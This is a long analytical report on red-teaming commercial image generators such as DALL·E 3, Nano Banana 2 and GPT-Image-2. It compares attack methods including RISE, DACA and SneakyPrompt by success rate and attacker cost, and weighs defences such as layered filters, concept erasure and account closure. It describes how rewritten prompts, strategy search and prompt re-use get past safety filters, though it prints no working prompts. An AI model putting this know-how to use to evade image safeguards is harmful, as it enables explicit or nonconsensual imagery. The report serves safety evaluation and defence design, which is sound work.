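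The rates are also for a determined attacker who has already studied the service, and they are considerably lower when the search stage is included. If both stages used all their calls, the combined confirmed rate was about 8.2% for DALL·E 3, 7.1% for Nano Banana 2 and 2.2% for GPT-Image-2.

Kharlapenko and colleagues do not give confidence intervals for these services. The second stage allowed at most 500 prompts, and 500 would give 95% intervals of roughly 11–17% for DALL·E 3, 7–12% for Nano Banana 2 and 2–5% for GPT-Image-2. The true uncertainty is greater, because all the prompts came from the same five strategies and another search might have found better or worse strategies.

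The evidence that commercial services differ is still strong. During the search stage, the confirmed rate on Leonardo.ai was about 26 times that on GPT-Image-2. A study that tested only one of the two could reasonably conclude that rewritten prompts work very well or that they rarely work, depending on which service it tested.

### Violence, hate and self-harm

Rates are low for nudity but not for all prohibited content. For four other categories, Kharlapenko and colleagues mostly report rates adjusted for the judge's precision instead of confirmed rates.

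| Category | DALL·E 3 | Nano Banana 2 | GPT-Image-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity, confirmed | 13.33% | 9.47% | 3.27% |
| Self-injury | 0.9% (confirmed) | 47.0% | 11.2% |
| Graphic violence | 5.4% | 20.9% | 19.1% |
| Hate | 32.9% | 21.3% | 31.0% |
| Suicide | 10.1% | 9.0% | 7.4% |

Eight of the twelve rates for these categories are higher than the rate for nudity on the same service. On GPT-Image-2, which did best on nudity, all four are higher. A longer search probably doesn't explain the difference, since the hate and suicide runs on GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana 2 used only 1,000 calls each.

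The adjusted figures are less certain than the confirmed ones. For hate and suicide on the two newer services, a single annotator labelled 60 images from each run, and only 30 of these scored high enough to count as successes. The judge's precision for hate on GPT-Image-2 was 0.60, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.42 to 0.75. That interval would put the adjusted rate between 22% and 39%, still far above the 3.27% for nudity.

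Deciding what counts as a violation is a more serious difficulty. Kharlapenko and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria for these categories are less strict than for nudity and depend more on context. Services may also deliberately allow some violent pictures, for example in historical or fictional scenes. Part of the gap could therefore reflect looser definitions. But the team found human-confirmed violations in every category on all three services, so the nudity results don't mean that rewritten prompts no longer work.

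For self-injury and graphic violence on DALL·E 3, the usual attacker model produced too few useful results, so the researchers switched to GPT-4.1. The low success rates in those two categories may reflect the limits of both attacker models as well as the strength of the service's defenses.

### Newer models in October 2026

OpenAI and Google released new image models after White Circle had finished its original tests. The company then ran RISE on two of them. EURweb, citing the news site Startup Fortune, reports these success rates for nudity:

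| Developer | Earlier model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Nano Banana 2: 9.5% | Nano Banana 2.1: 20.7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-Image-2: 3.3% | GPT-Image-2.5-Flare: 7.8% |

Both rates more than doubled. A prompt again counted as a success if at least one of three images broke the nudity rules. The figures for the earlier models match the confirmed rates in the original paper, which suggests that people also reviewed the new images. However, EURweb mentions only criteria calibrated against human reviewers.

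If each rate came from about 500 prompts, gaps this large would be unlikely to arise by chance. Variation between searches is harder to rule out as a cause. On the strict local system, RISE's runs ranged from 3.67% to 5.57%, so the best run's rate was about 1.5 times the worst's. The increases for the commercial models are larger than that, but each may come from a single search.

Some of the increase may also have come from White Circle starting its search on the newer models with strategies that had worked on the earlier ones. Kharlapenko and colleagues say that strategies found on one service can be used to start a search on another. The news reports do not say whether White Circle did this.

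White Circle suggests two other explanations, according to Watson. More capable generators may be better at following unusual instructions, including those in a rewritten prompt, or the developers may have prioritized new capabilities over safeguards. White Circle has not demonstrated either. Testing the first would require running the old and new generators behind identical filters, which only their developers can do.

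The results concern models in everyday use. TechRadar's *I tested Google Gemini's new Nano Banana 2.1 image generator against ChatGPT* reports that Google has added Nano Banana 2.1 to Gemini, and names Images 2.5 as its main rival. But ordinary users are much less likely than RISE to get explicit pictures, because they do not search systematically for weaknesses.

OpenAI's own tests of Images 2.5 gave a much lower rate, with about 0.5% of sexual prompts leading to a violation that a user would have seen, according to its system card. White Circle's 7.8% per prompt means that at least 2.6% of the images were violations. The two figures don't contradict each other, because OpenAI tested the Sunburst model and White Circle tested Flare, the judges were different, and RISE kept adjusting its approach to the service. A low violation rate on fixed prompts may therefore be a poor guide to how well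 a service will withstand an attacker who adapts.

Neither company initially answered questions about the specific findings from the technology site Ars Technica, according to Watson. White Circle told the site that it had shared its results with some AI laboratories through mutual contacts, Infobae reports. White Circle planned to present the study at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in November 2026 and to release the code. It is withholding the successful strategies, prompts and unsafe images, so other researchers could repeat the procedure but not check each original success. The news reports mention no independent replication of the October results.

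OpenAI did respond to an earlier finding by another security company, Mindgard. In June 2026, the BBC reported that Mindgard had obtained violent and sexualised images from ChatGPT by slightly altering a popular, harmless-looking prompt. MyJoyOnline's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find* reports that Mindgard had alerted OpenAI in May and received only an automated reply. After the BBC contacted OpenAI, the company added safeguards against that type of prompt. Nairametrics' *Researchers discover ChatGPT can be tricked into generating sexualised, violent images* (2026) reports that further small changes could still get past them. Mindgard's finding gives no success rate, but it shows why the failure of an old prompt is weak evidence that an operator has fixed the underlying problem.

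## What an attack costs

A low success rate protects a service only if failed attempts are expensive. About 3% of RISE's second-stage prompts for GPT-Image-2 produced a confirmed violation. An attacker can accept that rate at a cent per attempt but may not at a dollar. Deng and Chen estimate that a dollar buys 28 rewritten prompts, but their estimate includes only the cost of the language model and appears to rely on a price that is wrong by a factor of ten.

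### The parts of the cost

Suppose an attack uses N rewritten prompts. Its total cost is

T = F + N × (w + k × g + v).

F is the fixed cost of training an attacker model or searching for strategies. For each prompt, w is the cost of writing it with a language model, k is the number of calls to the target, g is the price of one call, and v is the cost of judging the pictures.

The cost per rewritten prompt is the total divided by N. With one call per prompt, the cost per accepted prompt is the total divided by N × B, where B is the bypass rate, and the cost per confirmed violation is the total divided by N × C, where C is the confirmed success rate. If a service accepts 75% of prompts but only 3% lead to confirmed violations, a confirmed violation costs 25 times as much as an accepted prompt.

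The formula assumes that the service charges for every call. If refused calls are free, the attacker pays only for calls that return a picture. In OpenAI's tests of Images 2.5, the service blocked 89.1% of sexual prompts. At that rate, an attacker would pay about nine times as much for images if the service charged for refusals.

Judging the images is partly a research expense. Someone who wants a forbidden picture can just look at the result, but a red team has to check its results consistently. An automated search also needs a judge to guide it.

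### DACA's language-model bill

In DACA, one language-model agent's output often becomes another's input, so the attacker pays for some text twice. Deng and Chen estimate that, with GPT-4, the agents' instructions cost $0.009 per rewritten prompt and the whole process costs $0.035. They call the $0.009 a fixed cost, but the attacker pays it for every prompt, so it belongs in w, not F.

With the smaller model Qwen-14B, a dollar buys 83 rewritten prompts, or about $0.012 each. Qwen-14B's prompts get through less often, so the gap narrows when the cost is per accepted prompt:

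GPT-4: $0.035 / 0.748 = $0.047

Qwen-14B: $0.012 / 0.468 = $0.026.

These figures depend on the price of GPT-4, which Deng and Chen give as $0.003 per 1,000 input tokens and $0.006 per 1,000 output tokens. CloudPrice, a price tracker, lists OpenAI's June 2023 version of GPT-4 at the equivalent of $0.03 and $0.06. CloudZero, which sells cloud cost management software, gives the same prices for the original GPT-4. Deng and Chen's prices are exactly a tenth of these, which suggests a misplaced decimal point.

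| | GPT-4, Deng and Chen's price | GPT-4, list price | Qwen-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per rewritten prompt | $0.035 | $0.35 | $0.012 |
| Rewritten prompts per dollar | 28 | 3 | 83 |
| Cost per accepted prompt | $0.047 | $0.47 | $0.026 |

At the list price, an accepted prompt from GPT-4 costs about 18 times as much as one from Qwen-14B, rather than just under twice as much. Using GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper version, would not explain the discrepancy. CloudZero lists it at $10 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, so a rewritten prompt would cost roughly 12 to 16 cents, depending on the mix of input and output tokens.

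The token count is also an estimate. Deng and Chen counted three characters as one word and 0.75 words as one GPT-4 token, which makes a token 2.25 characters long. English text usually averages about four characters per token. If they applied the conversion as described to English text, they overestimated the token count by a factor of about 1.8, and the corrected cost falls from 35 cents to about 20. A reasonable estimate for GPT-4 in 2023 is therefore 20 to 35 cents per rewritten prompt.

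Language models have become cheaper, as Deng and Chen expected. CloudZero lists GPT-4.1, a newer OpenAI model than the one they used, at $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens. At those prices, a rewritten prompt would cost about two to four cents by Deng and Chen's original token estimate, so their figure of 3.5 cents is about right for GPT-4.1.

A low price doesn't help an attacker if the model refuses the task, as GPT-4 did when Kharlapenko and colleagues reproduced PGJ. The attacker may then have to run a downloadable model, which adds the cost of hardware.

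### Adding the pictures

Deng and Chen's estimate leaves out image generation, which the attacker must also pay for. Prices depend on the model and the kind of picture, so the calculations here use an illustrative price of 5 cents per call, not any company's list price.

If the service charges for every call, the cost per accepted prompt is (w + g) / B. For GPT-4 at its list price, this is

($0.35 + $0.05) / 0.748 = $0.53.

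For Qwen-14B, it is

($0.012 + $0.05) / 0.468 = $0.13.

When the price of an image is included for each attempt, GPT-4 costs about four times as much per accepted prompt as Qwen-14B, rather than 18 times as much without it. Qwen-14B's lower bypass rate matters more in this comparison because each failed prompt also wastes the money spent on an image.

The pricing error can change which model looks cheaper. With Deng and Chen's price for GPT-4, an accepted prompt would cost 11 cents with GPT-4 and 13 cents with Qwen-14B, and GPT-4 would be cheaper whenever an image call cost more than about 2.6 cents. At the list price, GPT-4 would be cheaper only if an image call cost more than 55 cents. If refused calls are free, Qwen-14B is cheaper at any image price, because the image cost per accepted prompt is then the same with either model.

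DACA's published rates are bypass rates, so none of these figures is a cost per violation. If half of the accepted prompts produced prohibited pictures, each violation would cost about $1.07 with GPT-4 at the list price. If one in ten did, each would cost $5.35, about 150 times the published 3.5 cents.

### Target calls per success

Because image prices change, it is often better to compare methods by calls to the target model than by dollars. However, some studies report the average number of calls per sensitive prompt attempted, including failures, which understates how many calls a method needs for each success, especially if it fails often. Dividing that average by the success rate gives the number of calls per success.

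| Method | Target | Published count | Calls per success | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt | DALL·E 2 | 24.5 calls per search | 24 to 43 | None; a similarity score |
| Reason2Attack | Stable Diffusion 1.4 with two added filters | 2.5 prompts per request, four pictures each | About 11 pictures | A vision-language model |
| CRACK | Stable Diffusion 1.4 with added filters | 6 queries per prompt | 6 to 8 | Q16 or NudeNet |
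| RISE, second stage | DALL·E 3 | 3 calls per prompt | 22.5 | Gemini, then people |
| RISE, second stage | Nano Banana 2 | 3 calls per prompt | 32 | Gemini, then people |
| RISE, second stage | GPT-Image-2 | 3 calls per prompt | 92 | Gemini, then people |

SneakyPrompt has a range because its average of 24.5 calls may or may not include failed searches. It took 24.5 calls per success if the average excludes failures, or 43 if it includes them, because the success rate was 57.15%. The standard deviation was almost 21 calls, so some prompts took only a few calls and others came close to the limit of 60.

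Reason2Attack tries at most six rewritten prompts per request and counts a failed request as six. It averages 2.5 rewritten prompts per request and succeeds on 90% of requests, which works out to 2.8 prompts per success, or about 11 pictures at four per prompt. A service that charges by the picture may bill for all of them. Training also needs an image generator, and a single pass through the 2,490 training prompts involves nearly 20,000 rewritten ones. Reason2Attack ran these on an open-source generator, so training took computing time but incurred no per-picture fees.

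Wen and colleagues report six queries per prompt for CRACK, compared with up to 39.96 for SneakyPrompt and 29.55 for JailFuzzer. They define a query as a request to the image generator, but they reach six by counting one assessment from the model that imitates filters and one score from the model that measures progress in each of three rounds. The six queries are therefore not necessarily image requests, and the comparison may be between CRACK's calls to language models and SneakyPrompt's calls to an image generator.

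If CRACK also used six queries per prompt on DALL·E 3, its success rates of 39–49% would imply 12 to 15 queries per success. RISE's figure is higher, at 22.5 calls, but the two studies used different judges and different kinds of sensitive prompts, so the figures don't show which method would need fewer queries under the same standard.

In Kharlapenko and colleagues' tests, MACPrompt typically stopped after about 30 calls to the target model per prompt, but it produced no confirmed violation on DALL·E 3, so its number of calls per success there is undefined. RPG-RT needed 330 calls for each image that Gemini flagged, or about 59 after retraining with Gemini as the judge.

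To measure what an attacker would need without guidance, Wen and colleagues also had a language model write 10,000 random paraphrases of sensitive prompts. They counted how many passed the filters and still matched the text closely enough. With a text filter alone, 12.3% did. Adding an image filter reduced this to 2.7%, and adding a third filter that compares text and picture reduced it to 0.4%, or one in 250. They used a similarity score, not a judge, to assess the match, so each real violation might take even more paraphrases.

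### RISE's search and its price

RISE's figures of 22.5, 32 and 92 calls per success exclude the calls it makes in its first stage, when it searches for good strategies. That stage can take another 2,500 calls per service. Kharlapenko and colleagues make fewer calls in this stage by testing each new strategy briefly and dropping it if it does clearly worse than the one it came from. The short test uses three to five scenes with three calls each, or nine to 15 calls in total.

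The search also produces violations, so there are several ways to calculate the average. The table assumes that each stage used its full budget.

| Service | Calls per confirmed success during the search | Calls in the second stage | Average over both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 58 | 22.5 | 36 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 52 | 32 | 42 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 197 | 92 | 138 |
| Leonardo.ai | 7.5 | Not reported | Not reported |

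The search figures are the best guide for an attacker who starts from nothing and wants one picture. On GPT-Image-2, that attacker should expect to need about 200 calls, possibly more, because the first strategies are likely to be the weakest. An attacker who wants many different pictures can spread the search calls over all of them. If only second-stage successes are useful, the total of 4,000 calls works out to 60 per success on DALL·E 3, 84 on Nano Banana 2 and 245 on GPT-Image-2.

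A successful prompt may produce two or three prohibited pictures, so the number of calls per prohibited picture could be as low as a third of these figures.

OpenAI has retired DALL·E 3, so converting to dollars is useful only for the newer services. The next table applies three illustrative prices to the average over both stages, assuming refused calls cost as much as accepted ones.

| Service | 1 cent per call | 5 cents per call | 20 cents per call |
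|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana 2 | $0.42 | $2.10 | $8.42 |
| GPT-Image-2 | $1.38 | $6.89 | $27.57 |

The 4,000 calls would cost $40, $200 or $800. A company or a determined individual could afford that, but it is a lot to pay for a single picture. If refused calls were free, the bill would fall by an amount that depends on how many calls the services refused, but the published success rates don't include that number.

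The October 2026 results suggest that successful attacks on newer models take fewer calls. The success rates EURweb reported imply about 14 calls per success on Nano Banana 2.1 and 38 on GPT-Image-2.5-Flare, less than half as many as in the second-stage tests of their predecessors. These figures exclude whatever White Circle spent on the search.

### How re-use changes the cost

Re-use avoids the cost of writing and finding a new prompt. Let D be the cost of finding a prompt that works, and let r be the chance that it works again on any later call. After m further calls, the average cost per success is

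(D + m × g) / (1 + m × r).

As m grows, D matters less and the average approaches g / r. Re-use can therefore make the language model's cost negligible, but the attacker still has to pay for the pictures.

DACA's re-use rates show how quickly this happens. With GPT-4 at its list price and pictures at 5 cents, the first accepted picture costs 53 cents. DALL·E 3 accepted GPT-4's selected prompts on 83% of later calls, so after ten re-uses the average falls to

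($0.53 + 10 × $0.05) / (1 + 10 × 0.83) = $0.11.

After a prompt has been re-used 100 times, the average cost per picture is less than 7 cents. With Qwen-14B, whose selected prompts passed 95% of the time, the average is 6 cents after ten re-uses. The choice of attacker model changes the cost of the first picture by a factor of four, but it changes the average after 100 re-uses by only about a cent.

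These averages are somewhat too low, because a prompt good enough for Deng and Chen's re-use test would cost more to find than one that just gets through.

SneakyPrompt's prompts for DALL·E 2 worked every time they were re-used, by its own measure. Each further picture therefore took one call, while the original search took at least 24. Re-use helped CRACK much less. Its old prompts succeeded on 22–25% of calls to DALL·E 3, so another success took four or five calls. That is still fewer than starting again would take, if a new prompt needs 12 to 15 queries per success and those queries are comparable to calls to the target model.

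Reusing a prompt mostly produces more versions of the same scene, which may help someone choose the most convincing version of a fake photograph. But once they have one good picture, they can copy and share it for almost nothing, however many calls it took to make.

RISE re-uses strategies instead of individual prompts, so the later pictures can show new scenes. If n is the number of confirmed successes in the second stage, the average number of calls on GPT-Image-2 is

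2,500 / n + 92.

The figure is 245 with about 16 successes, as in the published test. It would be 117 with 100 successes and about 94 with 1,000, if the strategies kept working equally well. Starting a search on another service with the same strategies could spread part of the cost over more successes.

### Hardware, labour and lost access

Published call counts leave out the hardware needed to run the model that writes the prompts. Kharlapenko and colleagues ran their language model on four Nvidia H200 graphics processors, each with 141 GB of memory. At an illustrative rental price of $3 an hour each, the four processors cost $12 an hour, the same as 240 pictures at 5 cents each. The length of the run depends mainly on the image service's response time and request limits, so slow responses or strict limits increase the hardware bill.

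The team's four processors may be more than an attacker needs. The model has 32 billion parameters, which take up about 64 GB in a common 16-bit format, so it should fit on one H200.

CRACK took 123 seconds per prompt on one Nvidia A100 processor. At $3 an hour, that costs about 10 cents, excluding fees for its language model or a commercial image service. Wen and colleagues found that running more than three rounds did not raise CRACK's success rate.

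Collecting the training data for an attacker model can cost far more than training it. In one of Kharlapenko and colleagues' experiments, each training run took about 15 minutes on four processors, or roughly $3 at the same rental price. The data came from 11,500 calls to the target, which would cost $575 at 5 cents each. The team avoided this charge by using its local system, but the gains did not transfer to DALL·E 3. Testing two versions of each of PromptTune's 66,000 training prompts would have cost $6,600 on a commercial service at the same price per call.

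In the two stages of the nudity tests on DALL·E 3, Nano Banana 2 and GPT-Image-2, Gemini flagged about 430 prompts, each with at most three pictures, so people would have had to review at most about 1,300 pictures. At ten seconds per picture, one reviewer would need less than four hours. Checking the judge took more work, because three or four people labelled many of the roughly 1,300 pictures used for that check. At the same pace, labelling every picture three times would take about 11 hours.

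This labour makes a careful study more expensive than an attack. An attacker who wants one picture can stop at the first good result and doesn't need to know how often the judge is wrong. A research team has to keep going because it is estimating a success rate.

An attacker may also lose access to the service. If a replacement account costs *a* dollars and the operator closes accounts after *L* refused calls on average, each refusal adds *a* / *L* dollars to the cost of the attack. For example, a $10 account that lasts for 50 refusals adds 20 cents per refusal, four times the illustrative price of a picture. Most of RISE's calls on GPT-Image-2 failed, so if many of those failures were refusals, replacing accounts could cost more than the pictures. The published tests do not include this cost.

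An operator may block a working prompt or strategy before it has produced enough successes to justify the calls used to find it. If OpenAI had blocked RISE's strategies after ten confirmed successes in the second stage, RISE would have averaged about 340 calls per success on GPT-Image-2, compared with 117 if OpenAI had blocked them after 100.

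## What lowers the success rate or raises the cost

Blocking a working strategy raises the cost of each success, but an operator can do this only after the strategy has produced some prohibited pictures. Other defences aim to stop a rewritten prompt on its first try by inspecting the prompt or the finished picture, or by changing what the generator can draw. All of these defences can also lead to refusals or worse pictures for people who are doing nothing wrong.

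### Screening the prompt

Deng and Chen tested a defence against DACA's long prompts, in which the service summarises each prompt and screens the summary. This might reveal what the details describe together, but over 95% of the summarised prompts still passed. A summary of harmless-sounding parts usually sounds harmless too. Deng and Chen don't say how many prompts they summarised or whether the pictures broke any rules. The 95% is higher than the 74.8% of GPT-4's prompts that DALL·E 3 accepted on the first call, so they probably started with prompts that had already worked. Such prompts sometimes fail on re-use even without being summarised, so the defence may have stopped almost nothing.

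GuardT2I, a defence from 2024, uses a language model to translate the generator's internal representation of a prompt back into ordinary words, which a filter then checks. This is suited to catching meaningless strings that a reader can't interpret but that still lead the generator to produce the scene. It is less clearly useful against fluent prose that openly describes each part of the scene.

The number of legitimate requests a text filter blocks limits how strict it can be. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are prohibited. A filter with a false-positive rate of 1% blocks 9,990 of the 999,000 legitimate requests. Even if it also blocks every prohibited request, only about one in eleven blocked requests is prohibited.

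*JailbreakDiffBench* (Jin, Weng and colleagues, 2025) measured both kinds of error for 12 text-filter configurations, using 10,000 harmless prompts from real users, 3,750 harmful prompts and 2,000 prompts designed to evade filters. The last column below applies some of the false-positive rates it reports to the same million requests.

| Text filter | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts blocked | Legitimate requests blocked per million |
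|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 15.6% | 1.55% | 15,500 |
| DistilBERT classifier | 63.5% | 2.22% | 22,200 |
| NSFW text classifier | 83.5% | 14.62% | 146,100 |
| Microsoft Azure moderation | 32.4% | 0.24% | 2,400 |
| Google moderation | 75.9% | 9.63% | 96,200 |
| OpenAI moderation | 43.8% | 0.14% | 1,400 |
| GPT-4o-mini with examples | 76.6% | 6.68% | 66,700 |
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 54.81% | 547,600 |

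GPT-4o caught the largest share of harmful prompts but blocked more than half of the harmless ones, too many for any public service. OpenAI's moderation classifier blocked the smallest share of harmless prompts but missed more than half of the harmful ones. Even its 0.14% rate of mistaken refusals would mean about 5.6 million a week if each of the 4 billion images that OpenAI reports making every week came from one request.

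Clearer instructions helped more than a larger model. Giving GPT-4o-mini worked examples cut its false positives from 13.8% to 6.7%, but the share of harmful prompts it caught also fell, from 84.0% to 76.6%. These models are now old, and the safety reasoning model in OpenAI's current image service may do better on both measures.

Wrong labels in a test set can also distort the results. Jin and colleagues had people relabel I2P, one of the prompt sets used to test CRACK, and found that 36.3% of its prompts were harmless or irrelevant. A study that relied on the original labels would have penalized a filter for correctly allowing those prompts.

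The 2,000 evasive prompts came from an older method that optimises strings of text, not from a language model writing fluent prose. *AEIOU* (2024), a paper about another defence, points out that a filter that resists one kind of attack may not resist another. In *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of attack on Stable Diffusion 1.4. A text classifier was good at catching the optimised strings but let through many of the prompts written by language models. A keyword filter was weakest against the optimised strings.

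That comparison did not include harmless prompts, so it gives no false-positive rates. The same is true of the PGJ study, which used GPT-4o as a text filter. An operator could make either filter stricter to catch more rewritten prompts, but neither study measured how many legitimate requests that would block.

### Checking the finished picture

Deng and Chen suggested checking the image itself, but warned that image checks cost more and take longer than text checks, which could discourage services from using them. This is no longer much of an obstacle, as OpenAI and Google both check finished images.

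A rough calculation suggests that checking either the text or the picture costs little compared with making the picture. At the list price for GPT-4.1, a check that reads 1,500 tokens of picture and policy and writes a 50-token verdict costs about a third of a cent, or 7% of the illustrative 5 cents for making the picture. A text check that reads 500 tokens would cost less than half as much, so Deng and Chen were right that the text check is cheaper. An operator running its own model would probably pay less than the list price for either check.

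The delay also seems modest. Villa and colleagues found that the DALL·E 3 refusals they attribute to an image filter came only slightly later than a typical successful picture. The main waste is generating pictures that the service then discards, which adds about 0.1% to the cost of image generation if one request in a thousand is prohibited.

The accuracy of an extra image filter is a harder problem than its price. Kharlapenko and colleagues tested judges on labelled pictures, and their results also show how such a filter might perform against fluent rewritten prompts. DALL·E 3 had already let through every picture in their DALL·E 3 nudity set. Used as a filter, Gemini with written criteria would have wrongly blocked 13% of the pictures that were not explicit, and InternVL2 57%. NudeNet would have wrongly blocked very few of the non-explicit pictures but missed almost all the explicit ones.

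These false-positive rates are higher than ordinary traffic would produce, because the pictures came from attempts to break the rules and some were borderline. Most people's requests produce nothing close to nudity. False positives would most affect people whose legitimate work is near the boundary, such as medical illustrators and life-drawing teachers.

### Why layers overlap

Suppose a text filter misses 30% of prohibited requests and an image filter misses 10%. If their errors are independent, both miss only 3%. If every request that the image filter misses also gets past the text filter, the pair misses 10%, and the text filter has added nothing except an earlier refusal. In general, if the two miss rates are m₁ and m₂ and the correlation between their misses is ρ,

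share missed by both = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)).

Even a correlation of 0.2 nearly doubles the share in this example, from 3% to 5.7%.

In *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, Zhang and colleagues sent 6,432 plainly worded sensitive prompts to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and made two pictures from each. They counted a prompt as a success if an automated judge found the prohibited content in either picture.

| Filters added | Prompts that still produced a prohibited picture |
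|---|---|
| None | 79.0% |
| Keyword list | 11.9% |
| Text classifier | 17.0% |
| CLIP-NSFW image filter | 66.2% |
| Q16 image filter | 51.0% |
| All four | 8.9% |

If the filters' errors were independent, the four together would have let through about 1.4%. The actual share was 8.9%, more than six times as high. The published average of 17.0% for the text classifier may be wrong, since its results for the 14 categories average 24.7%. Using 24.7% raises the expected share to 2.0%, still far below the actual share.

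The overlap between filters varied by subject. No explicit sexual prompt got past all four filters. For political figures, the text classifier alone cut the success rate from 91.4% to 30.7%, and the keyword list alone cut it to 17.8%. Combining all four filters lowered it only to 17.7%, because the classifier and the image filters blocked almost no requests that the list had missed.

The keyword list probably performed better in this test than it would in practice, because the researchers built it for the categories in their own benchmark. The more general word list in *JailbreakDiffBench* caught only 15.6% of harmful prompts. The researchers also tested their list on plain prompts. Rewritten prompts avoid the telltale words, so the list would lose much of its advantage and the other filters would have to catch more.

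Adding a second filter can also block more legitimate requests. Two filters that each block 1% of them will together block nearly 2% if their errors are independent, and 1% if they always make the same mistakes. Filters that miss different things work best together, but they are also likely to block legitimate requests from different users.

Layering filters still forces an attacker to make more attempts. When CRACK's developers tested random paraphrases, adding two more filters to a text filter raised the number needed per success from about eight to 250. A guided search needs fewer because it concentrates on paraphrases that all the filters miss.

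### Changing the generator

Rewording a request matters much less if the generator cannot draw the prohibited scene. Some methods edit the model's parameters to weaken the link between certain words and pictures, and others retrain the model. In *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced a prohibited picture for 74.2% of violent prompts. Two editing methods, UCE and SPEED, reduced this to about 37%, and a third, RECE, to 20%.

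RECE, the strongest of the three, also did the most damage to ordinary pictures. On 3,000 harmless prompts, the average CLIP similarity between prompt and picture fell from 0.310 to about 0.297 with UCE and SPEED, and to 0.284 with RECE. A retraining method called MACE, which gave strong protection in nearly every category, lowered it to 0.251. Using RECE to remove copyrighted cartoon characters made the model unusable. This damage affects everyone who uses such a generator, including people who would never trigger a filter.

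Removing a concept may also be less complete than it looks, because the tests used plain prompts. *AEIOU* describes attacks that search for wordings that still produce content developers have tried to remove.

*GuardPaint* (2026) checks the picture while the generator is still making it and redraws only the part that looks prohibited. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, it reduced DACA's success rate from 8.25% to 1.94%. The benefit depended on the generator and the attack. On FLUX.1-dev, a newer model, SneakyPrompt's rate fell only from 8.25% to 6.99%, and some of the repaired pictures had blurred or incoherent areas.

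These results come from the developers, who took the undefended rates from *JailbreakDiffBench* instead of measuring them again, so some of the apparent improvement may come from differences between the two tests. The paper also overstates its results, for example by describing a fall from 5.25% to 3.92% as a reduction to near zero. Scores for picture quality and fidelity reportedly stayed within 0.05 of the undefended model's, but a change of that size could be substantial if the scores behave like CLIP similarity.

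### Revealing less to an attacker

Villa and colleagues propose six countermeasures, most of which limit what an attacker can learn from refusals. They describe these as relatively cheap patches but did not measure how much any of them would lower the success rate.

A service could delay each refusal until a successful picture would normally have arrived, so that response times no longer show which filter acted. To make the delays convincing, it would draw them from the distribution of its real response times. Villa and colleagues found that standard statistical distributions fitted these times well. However, users refused by mistake would wait as long as those who receive a picture. The delay would also achieve little in services whose error messages already name the stage of the refusal, as some of OpenAI's do.

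Two related proposals are to remove unnecessary technical information from the user interface and to hide the revised prompt, as OpenAI's current image models do. Hiding the prompt deprives attackers of a useful clue, but honest developers also lose a way to see why a picture differs from their request.

The remaining proposals concern the filters more directly. A service could translate prompts before screening them, so that its filters work equally well in every language. A company could use the same filters for all its image models, so that older models are not easier to attack. It could also keep a temporary list of refused prompts and immediately reject any repeats.

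The list of refused prompts removes the benefit of repeating a prompt. If a prompt has a 10% chance of passing on each independent try, ten tries give it a 65% chance of passing at least once. With the list, only the first try counts, so the chance stays at 10%. The list does not block new wordings, and a prompt refused by mistake stays blocked until its entry expires.

None of this has much effect on one-pass rewriting, which doesn't use feedback from the service. It should have more effect on methods that learn from each refusal, but RISE learns mainly from the pictures it receives, which a service cannot hide from its users.

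### Refusals, accounts and known prompts

A service can also judge an account by its whole record. Villa and colleagues suggest looking for successive prompts that are unusually similar and for results that keep switching between refusals and pictures. Both signs fit SneakyPrompt, but they fit RISE less well because its prompts vary more. They can also fit an ordinary user who is refining a picture a few words at a time.

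Closing accounts limits an attack more when more of its prompts are refused. Suppose a service closes an account after ten refusals. With GPT-4 as the attacker model, DALL·E 3 refused about a quarter of DACA's prompts, so an account would last for about 40 prompts, and 30 of them would get through. OpenAI's Images 2.5 blocked 89% of sexual prompts in the company's own tests. At that rate, an account would last for about 11 prompts.

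At that rate, a search with 2,500 target calls would use up about 223 accounts. At $10 each, the accounts would cost about $2,230, compared with $125 for the calls at 5 cents each. Account closure could therefore deter a long search much more than the price of images, but it would do little against an attacker who already has a prompt that reliably works.

Most honest users would be safe under a rule that closes accounts after ten refusals. Someone who makes 100 requests, each with an independent 1% chance of a mistaken refusal, has less than a one in ten million chance of reaching ten. But some users get mistaken refusals much more often. A horror illustrator whose prompts are mistakenly refused 15% of the time would expect 15 refusals in 100 requests and would probably lose the account. Slower limits, warnings and human review before closure would reduce this harm, but would also give an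 attacker more time.

There is little evidence on how well account measures work in practice. In one experiment by Villa and colleagues, DALL·E 3 refused 1,652 of the 3,402 prompts, but the researchers still completed the experiment within the normal rate limits. RISE's searches also used thousands of calls. The services did not stop these determined research teams, who may have used several accounts, but these cases do not indicate how many less persistent attackers gave up. Villa and colleagues acknowledge that a well-funded attacker can rotate accounts and internet addresses, and that keeping records across requests creates privacy risks.

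Blocking known prompts mainly reduces re-use. Kharlapenko and colleagues say that operators often block human-written prompts that used to work. Blocking is less effective against a search over strategies, since one strategy can produce many prompts that look different. In the Mindgard case, small changes also got past a newly added safeguard.

### Models that users run themselves

Filters and account rules apply only on the service that runs them. Someone who downloads an open-source generator can switch off its filters and has no account for a provider to close, so they don't need a rewritten prompt.

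According to IBTimes UK's *One Prompt Was Enough to 'Undress' Women and Children*, the European nonprofit AI Forensics tested the nine most popular image-editing models on Hugging Face, a site that hosts open-source models. Seven complied with a plain request to make a person in a picture topless. The group also set up editing tools that recorded requests without producing pictures. The tools received more than 1,000 requests in a week, 73% of them sexual. Most of the sexual requests were attempts to undress someone, and nearly 7% of those attempts involved children. People who try an unfamiliar editing tool are not a fair sample of all users, but the demand clearly extended beyond researchers.

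AI Forensics wants Hugging Face to filter prompts and pictures. Hugging Face could do this for tools that run on its own servers, but not for copies people have already downloaded.

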